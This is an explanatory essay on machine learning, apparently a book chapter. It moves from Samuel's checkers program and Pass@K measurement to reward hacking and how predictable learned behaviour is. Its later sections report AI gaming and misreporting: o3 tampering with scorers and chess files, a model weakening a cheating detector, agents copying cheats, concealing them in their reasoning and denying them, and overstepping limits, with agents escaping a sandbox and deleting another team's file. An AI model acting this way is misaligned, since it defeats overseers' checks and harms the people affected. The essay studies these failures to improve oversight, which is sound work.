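Samuel had published the program's workings in 1959, so readers can check what he put in. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted features, such as control of the centre. Samuel gave it a list of 38 features, of which it used 16 at a time and kept the rest in reserve. During play, it compared the score it had given an earlier position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. After each move, it gave the least useful feature a mark. A feature with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and the one at the front took its place.

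The program also played against itself. One player, Alpha, kept learning during the game, while the other, Beta, kept the same settings throughout. If Alpha won, Beta copied its settings. After Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck on a local peak.

In an early series of 28 games, Samuel's program replaced 29 features, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. Samuel did not choose these results. There are about 22 billion ways to pick 16 features from 38, even before setting any weights, so he could not have considered them all. He describes the correct signs and weights as "unknown and unspecified".

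However, the program could not add features to the list. Samuel wanted it to generate its own, but found no satisfactory way to do this. He also fixed the sign of one further feature, so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. He notes that with that sign reversed, the program would have learned to get better at losing its pieces.

### Three meanings of "new"

Wiener and Samuel could agree on all these facts and still disagree about originality, because behaviour can be new in different ways. It is new to the programmer if the programmer didn't foresee it, new to the system if the system could not have produced it before learning, and new to everyone if nobody knew of it, as with a theorem that nobody had proved.

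Wiener's warning requires only that the machine's behaviour be new to its programmer. If people can't foresee what a machine will do, they may fail to stop it in time, even if it has no will and could have made the same move by chance before it learned anything. Turing's replies to Lovelace rest on the same condition. Samuel's program clearly met it, since it learned to play better than he did.

Samuel claimed that nothing comes out which has not been put in, and so denied that behaviour can be new to the system. In one sense he is right, because his rules and the opponent's moves determined everything the program did. But the theorems of geometry follow from its axioms in the same way, and people still had to discover them. If "put in" includes the games the program learned from, the claim also applies to people, who learn from teachers and opponents. Turing asked who could be certain that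 their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching.

Samuel's point about will is more convincing. A search doesn't need to want anything to find a move that nobody foresaw. This may matter when deciding who is responsible for the result, but it doesn't answer Wiener, whose argument doesn't depend on machines having a will.

Neither man needed the program to find something nobody knew before, and there is little sign that it did. Samuel wrote in a 1967 follow-up article, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the program was much improved but still could not outplay masters. It had won a famous game against a strong player, Robert Nealey, in 1962. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Samuel's work left a false impression that draughts was "solved", and researchers largely ignored the game for more than 25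 years.

### Counting attempts

For a language model, "new to the system" is a useful term only if it depends on how many attempts the system would need. A model picks each token at random, and almost no token has a probability of exactly zero, so even an untrained model could in principle write any text, including a correct proof of an unsolved conjecture. Similarly, Michie's boxes started with a bead for every legal move.

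Researchers measure this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a question is right. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, then

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A model that solves a problem on only 2% of attempts has about a 48% chance (1 − 0.98³²) of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. This probability is called Pass@32.

Training can raise Pass@1 while lowering Pass@32. Here is an invented test with one easy question and one hard one:

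| | Chance per attempt, easy question | Chance per attempt, hard question | Average Pass@1 | Average Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 74% |
| After training | 90% | 0.5% | 45% | 57% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but it has nearly lost the ability to solve the hard question.

Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning mostly makes language models more likely to give solutions they could already produce. They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after this training. The trained models did better when given a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them when given many. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend the range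 of problems it could solve.

Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied later in 2025 that Pass@K also counts lucky guesses. With the 1,000 possible answers in the AIME mathematics contest, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model, and found that the trained model then stayed ahead however many attempts they allowed. This is a good objection to the mathematics results but a weaker one to the programming results, because a random guess almost never produces a working program.

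In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, however, the trained model did no better than the original, or did worse, when both were given many attempts.

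Making the steps a model can already take more likely could lead to new solutions. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will get all ten right about once in ten billion attempts. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 80%, the model will solve the whole problem about 11% of the time. The model could take every step before this training, but nobody would have seen it produce the full solution, so in this case there is little practical difference between selecting behaviour and inventing it.

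### Two training methods, 32 attempts

The training method may also affect whether a model's range narrows. Ba and colleagues measured Pass@K when they compared GRPO, which varies a model's answers, with an evolution strategy, which varies its parameters. They trained three models on school mathematics and tested each on six sets of questions, including mathematics, programming and science. Models trained with GRPO scored below the original model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of these 18 comparisons, while those trained with the evolution strategy did so in five.

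The table gives average scores in per cent. The averages cover the six tests for these three models and four mathematics tests for the fourth model, which trained on harder mathematics.

| Model | Attempts | Original | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| | 32 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| | 32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
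| Qwen, 7 billion | 1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| | 32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-trained Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| | 32 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

For all four models, GRPO was best with one attempt and the evolution strategy was best with 32. But the differences at 32 attempts were small. On the largest model, the evolution strategy gained only 0.1 points over the original, and it lost half a point on single attempts. Some of the mathematics tests are also very short. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points.

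Two of the six tests in the first experiment are poor measures of what a model can do in 32 attempts, because they are multiple-choice. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, random guessing would succeed at least once in 32 attempts 99.99% of the time, which is better than any of the models did. A higher Pass@32 on this test may only mean that a model's guesses are more varied. The evolution strategy's largest gain at 32 attempts was on GPQA, where it raised the Llama model from 90.4% to 95.5%. Without the two multiple-choice tests, the evolution strategy still has the highest average at 32 attempts on all three models and GRPO still has the lowest. GRPO scores below the original model in 10 of the remaining 12 comparisons.

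The fourth model is an exception to the pattern that Yue and colleagues described, since GRPO improved its average on the mathematics tests even at 32 attempts. On four tests outside mathematics, however, both methods slightly lowered its score at 32 attempts, GRPO by 0.6 points and the evolution strategy by 0.3.

Ba and colleagues connect GRPO's losses to a fall in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its choices. If the tokens that earn rewards are already likely, GRPO makes them even more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives. When they trained the smallest Qwen model on school mathematics, its entropy on GPQA fell a lot with GRPO but changed little with the evolution strategy.

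They also give a mathematical reason why a varied population can help. Suppose one variant of a model solves a problem 40% of the time and another never does. One attempt from each gives a 40% chance of solving it, while two attempts from a single model that succeeds 20% of the time, the same average rate, give a 36% chance. But an evolution strategy ends with one model, not a population. The proof that this model also benefits assumes that its success rates stay close to a weighted average of the variants' rates, with better variants weighted more heavily.

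### Whether imitation can lead to discoveries

Pass@K tests use questions whose answers people already know, so they can't show whether a system has found something nobody knew before. In June 2026, Richard Sutton claimed that supervised generative AI, which learns from examples, cannot make discoveries.

AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, gives some support to the claim that a learning algorithm can invent behaviour. The move surprised expert commentators. DeepMind reported that the part of the program trained to predict human moves gave it a probability of about one in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. AlphaGo chose the move by looking ahead and evaluating the resulting positions, an ability it had learned partly from self-play.

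The Unique Games Conjecture is a harder test. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. Some of these puzzles have a set of choices that satisfies nearly all the rules, while in others every set of choices breaks nearly all of them. The conjecture is that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction.

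Generative AI can therefore make discoveries. Sutton's narrower claim about supervised learning could still be true, because OpenAI also trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and he could credit the discovery to that training.

But this defence conflicts with Yue and colleagues' conclusion. If reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of solutions a model can already produce, a model that had only learned to predict text could probably have found the proof too, given enough attempts and a way to check them. Sutton's claim is more plausible in a weaker form, that imitation alone provides no way to distinguish good new ideas from bad ones, so something else has to test them. Lean can check formal proofs, even if the model that wrote them learned only from examples.

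OpenAI could test this by giving the conjecture to a version of its model from before reinforcement learning and checking every attempt with Lean. If that version found a proof, reinforcement learning would have reduced the number of attempts needed but not been necessary for the discovery. If it failed after millions of times as many attempts as the trained model needed, the proof would, for practical purposes, be new to the system.

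## What designers must still specify, and how it goes wrong

Designers who let a system learn its behaviour by trial still choose its objective, the parameters that may vary, the training environment, the starting point, any constraints and when to stop. Michie made all these choices for his matchbox machine, and Cully and colleagues made them for their six-legged robot.

| Choice | Matchbox machine | Six-legged robot |
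|---|---|---|
| Objective | Win, or failing that draw | Walk fast |
| Parameters that may vary | The number of beads of each colour in each box | 36 numbers that set how the joints move |
| Training environment | Games against Michie | A simulation of the undamaged robot |
| Starting point | Four beads of each colour for the opening move, fewer for later moves | Random gaits |
| Constraints | Legal moves only | One stored gait for each of 15,625 types |
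| When to stop | After Michie had lost eight games out of ten | After 40 million simulated gaits |

Designers must specify things that a programmer can leave unsaid. An engineer who writes a robot's gait by hand doesn't need a rule against shaking the motors to pieces, because nobody would write such a gait. A search compares candidates only on what the objective measures. If the objective is speed alone, a gait that reaches 0.32 metres per second and ruins the motors in a day ranks above one that reaches 0.31 and lets them last for years.

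### Tasks that a standard reward cannot express

The usual kind of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current situation, the action and the situation that follows, not on anything earlier. The learner tries to collect the largest total reward over time. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some tasks no Markov reward makes the right policies earn the highest total.

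One of their examples has two situations and two actions, and the learner should take each action in exactly one situation. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between two rooms, A and B, and repaints the room red or blue on each visit. Its owner wants the rooms in different colours and doesn't mind which is which. A Markov reward assigns points to each colour in each room, so there are four numbers, and each policy's score for a round trip is the sum of two of them.

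| Policy | Score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| A red, B blue | (red in A) + (blue in B) | Yes |
| A blue, B red | (blue in A) + (red in B) | Yes |
| Both red | (red in A) + (red in B) | No |
| Both blue | (blue in A) + (blue in B) | No |

The two acceptable policies together use each of the four numbers once, as do the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same total. Some unacceptable policy must therefore score at least as high as an acceptable one. For example, if the owner gives one point for red in A and one for blue in B, painting A red and B blue scores 2. But painting A blue and B red, which is also acceptable, scores 0, less than the 1 point for painting both rooms the same colour.

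The robot could learn the task if it kept track of the last colour it used, because the owner could then give it a point for each change of colour. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes follow-up work in which Abel and colleagues resolve a counterexample by adding information to what counts as the current situation. The limit therefore concerns what designers let the reward depend on. But extra memory multiplies the number of situations the robot must learn about. For example, remembering the last ten choices between two colours multiplies it by 1,024.

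Such tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, usually with four situations and three actions, and found some without a suitable reward in nearly every setting. They also wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. But the algorithm needs an exact description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies, and a designer who had both would have little need for learning by trial. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three more kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that call for caution about risk, and those that concern what could happen as well as what does.

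Most failures in practice have a more ordinary cause. A suitable reward exists, but the designers wrote a different one.

### How a search finds the gap

Reward hacking happens because the algorithm compares policies only by their scores, so it has no basis for rejecting a policy that scores well without doing what the designers want. In Qiu and colleagues' short-answer test, for example, a policy trained with GRPO produced nonsense of the right length.

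A bigger search is more likely to find a policy that exploits a flaw in the scoring. Suppose one policy in 10,000 does this and outscores all the policies that don't. An engineer who tries ten policies at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a search that tries 100,000 has a more than 99.99% chance and will keep the one it finds because it scores highest.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a program trained to play the video game *CoastRunners*. Players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress. OpenAI trained the program to maximise its score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where its boat could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it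 averaged 20% more points than human players.

OpenAI did not report a fix, but suggested several. A program could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or people could rate its races. It could also learn from many similar games that the goal is to finish, although it might carry over a wrong lesson, such as that driving off the road hardly matters.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the reward equals the change in some number assigned to each situation, such as the boat's distance along the course. If the boat earned a point for each metre it advanced and lost a point for each metre it went back, circling back to its starting point would earn it nothing (ignoring any discount for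 later rewards). Song and colleagues' reward for their racing drone worked in much the same way.

### Creatures that fall over and programs that return nothing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people running them. In the earliest famous case, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to crawl or walk, and his objective was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid, and fell over. When a rigid creature ten metres tall topples sideways, its centre moves five metres, which averages half a metre per second, and a taller creature does better. Some also somersaulted to get further. Sims fixed the objective by letting each creature settle before measuring its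 movement.

In another experiment, Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune had a sound objective but a flawed training environment. They wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. The networks earned a reward for eating food and a punishment for eating poison, and the researchers changed which objects were edible in each generation so that evolution could not build in the answers. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The objects always came in the order food, poison, food, poison, so a network only had to do the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. The researchers fixed this by randomizing the order. (Even with a sound objective and no such pattern, a policy can fail in situations that its training left out.)

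The third case involves GenProg, an algorithm that repairs faulty programs by evolving them until they pass a set of tests. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A test that also compared the lengths of the input and output would have rejected this. Lehman and colleagues report that better scoring, or a ban on certain behaviour, eventually led GenProg to produce working repairs.

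"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" contains stories picked from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so it can't show how often such surprises happen. It does suggest that the most common source of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. The problems were fairly simple to fix once somebody understood the trick, but noticing it was harder because the score looked like success.

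### Language models that break stated rules

Sims's creatures had no information about what he wanted except the score. Language models usually receive instructions in words but sometimes exploit the score anyway, which researchers commonly call cheating.

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of runs on a larger set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference might be because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one run, o3 was supposed to speed up a calculation, but instead it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed. When METR asked the model afterwards, ten times, whether this was what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

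*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found similar behaviour when it compared five models in four scenarios. The model o3 cheated by far the most, often when its instructions forbade it. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, summarises an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they could not beat. In 88% of its runs, o3 tampered with the game's files or software, and it never won fairly. A test with no honest way to win may exaggerate how often a model would cheat on ordinary work.

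Reinforcement learning seems to be part of why models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks that offered natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. They took the shortcuts at rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek-R1 model. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made from DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more often than V3 on the same tasks.

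A model that learns to cheat in training can also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating in 12% of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misconduct, although the model still cheated. This suggests that the model had linked cheating with other misconduct, and that permission to cheat removed the link.

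The documents made cheating more likely than in ordinary training, so the 12% is not an estimate for commercial models. The spread itself has more support. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned from examples to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, and then cheated much more often on tasks where it would do serious harm.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

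Cheating can also spread without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, each of which was one working session of a model. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

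Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

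An automatic check assigned the label and accepted any code that passed the visible tests. Mentioning this check in the instructions seems to have been enough to start the cheating. Of 68 agents working alone whose instructions mentioned it, 30 cheated without seeing another agent's cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions didn't mention it and whose shared record was empty. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. But seeing a cheat also shows agents how to cheat, and this must matter too, because many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

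The agents' parameters were frozen, so the change in behaviour had to come from what they had read. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figure was 39%. A handover like this would not so easily remove cheating that a model had learned in training.

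All the tasks in these experiments were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The 94% therefore measures how readily agents copy a cheat, but doesn't measure how often a team at work would come across one.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI safety company, published a comparison of models from several developers. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. It counted tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

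| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Rates can vary as much within one company as between companies. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Small gaps near the top mean little, because the range for Opus 5.5, for instance, would be 1.2% to 7.8% if Gray Swan used the customary 95% confidence level. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for its public tests itself and publishes the full data.

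Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated. That month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic appear to cheat less by default, but Vaid's results are a reason not to assume that a low rate for one agent will hold for a team.

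### Adding penalties

Penalising the trick can work, as it did when a stronger drift penalty stopped GRPO from producing nonsense, but a new rule can leave a new loophole. Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Lehman and colleagues report that this produced a creature shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which kicked up its foot as it fell over. It scored almost ten times as high as before without jumping. Similarly, when researchers limited the processor time GenProg's programs could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

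A penalty for cheating applies only when a monitor detects it, so an algorithm can avoid the penalty by hiding the cheating as well as by working honestly. Suppose honest work earns 6 points on average, while cheating earns 10 points, minus 20 if the monitor detects it. With a 50% chance of detection, cheating earns 10 − 10 = 0 points on average, so honest work is better. If the chance falls to 10%, cheating earns 10 − 2 = 8 points on average, which is more than honest work earns.

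In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a monitor that could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. Vaid recounts that when they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained heavily on it, models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Later work found that penalising only a model's final actions can also teach concealment. A monitor may therefore be more useful if its verdicts stay out of the reward.

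### Adding independent checks

If three checks each miss one cheat in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one cheat in a thousand gets past all three. But the share of cheating that goes undetected rises during training. Out of 100,000 different cheats, about 100 would pass all three checks, and these become more common because they earn rewards.

Charles Ofria ran into a version of this problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study mutations without letting the organisms copy themselves any faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms became faster anyway. The test environment always used the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

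Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the real one. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, and one that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. The separate test had now failed twice because organisms could pass it without behaving as he wanted. He finally succeeded by measuring organisms in the real environment and eliminating any that copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

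Checks also differ in how much they improve detection. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks: hidden tests, a search for changes to the test files, and another language model as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases, and the hidden tests added very little. Vaid still recommends running hidden tests before a system labels any work as accepted. Catching even a few extra cheats may be worthwhile if each one could spread through a team.

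Designers can also look for flaws before any training or testing begins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, studied past incidents and drew up a checklist of eight recurring flaws in how tests score AI agents. Such a checklist is easy to apply, but it covers only kinds of flaw that are already known.

### Asking people to judge results

People often recognise a bad result even when the scoring formula rewards it. In one GenProg experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files. Many programs suddenly got perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them by hand and found they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files, which made the scoring function give every program full marks. In another case from Lehman and colleagues' collection, an algorithm searched for arrangements of underground rock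 that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. Its best arrangements scored very well, but an expert saw at once that they were absurd.

At one minute each, checking 100,000 trials this way would take a person more than 40 working weeks, so developers often collect a limited number of human verdicts and train a second model to predict the rest. The system then learns whatever earns favourable verdicts, which can include behaviour that people approve by mistake, just as it can learn behaviour that a flawed formula rewards. In 2017, OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand trained on human verdicts had learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Vaid points to a similar effect in language models, which learn to produce what human evaluators prefer and tend to agree with users' opinions.

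Asking a system whether it cheated is not a reliable check. According to Constantin, most of the models that cheated in the British tests would not admit it when asked.

### Stating principles instead of cases

Designers can tell a language model in words what they want, but a list of forbidden acts has the same weakness as a list of situations. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. Without any warning, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden acts and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's own computer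 systems.

Designers can instead state the purpose and let the model work out what follows from it. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and take care over their work and the people it affects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

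The new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which is meant to address the gap that reward hacking exploits. A model that followed this principle would finish the boat race because it would consider why someone wanted a high score. OpenAI has also kept some rules in the Model Spec, with firm safety boundaries and a chain of command that determines which instructions apply when they conflict.

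Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. Difficult examples matter because a principle leaves more to interpretation than a rule. For instance, "faithfulness to human intent" doesn't specify what an agent should do when a user wants a test to pass and the test is wrong. Vaid instructed agents to stop and explain in that situation, but many still cheated.

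Writing a principle down doesn't make a model follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec and is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. If those methods use rewards, a person or another model will have to score how well each answer follows the spec, and the model being trained could learn to raise its score by only appearing to follow it.

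## How far learned behaviour can be predicted

Designers who hand a task to a search do not know exactly what they will get back. Critics often call the result unpredictable, but that word covers at least four separate questions:

1. What policy will a training run produce?
2. What will the finished policy do on a given input?
3. How often will it fail overall?
4. What effects will it have as its surroundings change?

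The same system can be predictable in some respects but not in others. Before Michie trained his matchbox machine, he could not have known that it would settle on corner openings. After training, anyone could work out the odds of each move by counting beads. Brooks measured how often his simulated versions of the machine lost, but each rate held for only one kind of opponent.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, draws similar distinctions for finished systems. A system may perform consistently even though its individual actions are hard to predict, and a commander who can predict those actions may still be unable to predict their effects.

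### Written programs and Rice's theorem

One objection is that hand-written programs are unpredictable too. Wendell Wallach, in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, calls software "notoriously unreliable" and notes that it often reaches users with thousands of errors.

This objection has some mathematical support. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it will ever print "fire". We could then take any program P, switch off its printing, and add a last instruction to print "fire". The new program would print "fire" if and only if P finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether P finishes. Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program.

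Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, and engineers can write a program so that such proofs are easier. If anything, the theorem applies more directly to written code than to learned policies, because written code can contain loops that never end, while a simple neural network does a fixed number of calculations on an input of fixed size. In principle, somebody could check such a network by trying every input, but in practice there are too many. Ten sensors that each report one of 256 values have about 10²⁴ possible readings, and checking a billion per second would take 38 million years.

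The remaining difference is that a fault is usually easier to trace and explain in a written program than in a learned one. When Zobrist's list for noughts and crosses loses to a corner opening, it loses because it lacks a line about the centre. A programmer can usually trace an error to a few lines of code, find out who wrote them and ask what they were trying to do. A learned fault comes from many parameters at once, most of which also contribute to behaviour that works, and nobody chose their values for a reason. The difference is one of degree, since some faults in large written programs also arise from the interaction of many parts, and researchers can sometimes narrow a learned fault down to one region of a network.

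### What a training run will produce

Training depends on chance, since the starting parameters and the actions tried are partly random. Researchers can see how much of a result is luck by changing only the seed for the random numbers. In 2017 Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings but different seeds. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average results differed so much that a reader could have thought they came from two different algorithms.

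Policies that score equally well may behave differently in conditions where they were not tested. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues reported that image-recognition networks trained with different random seeds did about equally well on ordinary test pictures, but their results differed on distorted ones. Those networks learned from labelled examples, but the same can happen when a system learns from rewards, because many settings of its parameters can earn the same reward.

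Average scores are easier to forecast, at least for language models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to the early part of a training run:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, and C is the computation used so far. M is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, a model might start at 0.25 with a ceiling of 0.61, where M is 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and B is 1. Its score would be 0.43 after 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.52 after 12,000 and 0.57 after 36,000, so each tripling of the computation adds less than the one before.

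Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run with an eight-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the forecast. The scores were based on 16 attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems held back from the training set.

Such forecasts work only for training methods that stay stable, and some of the variants Khatri and colleagues tried broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours. Small technical choices can also change the ceiling; more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), forecasts up to twice the computation were highly reliable for mathematics and for scores averaged across subjects, but varied more for programming and planning.

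Even a perfect forecast of a model's average score would leave most of its behaviour unpredicted. A curve of this kind might have predicted the rise in R1-Zero's mathematics scores, but not that the model would switch languages in the middle of its reasoning.

### A blind spot in Go

Anyone with a copy of a frozen policy can predict what it will do on a given input by running it on that input. If the policy acts at random, running it repeatedly gives an estimate of the odds of each action. Its behaviour is harder to predict on inputs that nobody has thought to try.

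KataGo, a freely available Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. The attackers played against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could query its network on any position but had no access to its parameters.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues fixed this fault in the learned policy with a short written rule that forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The attacker then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

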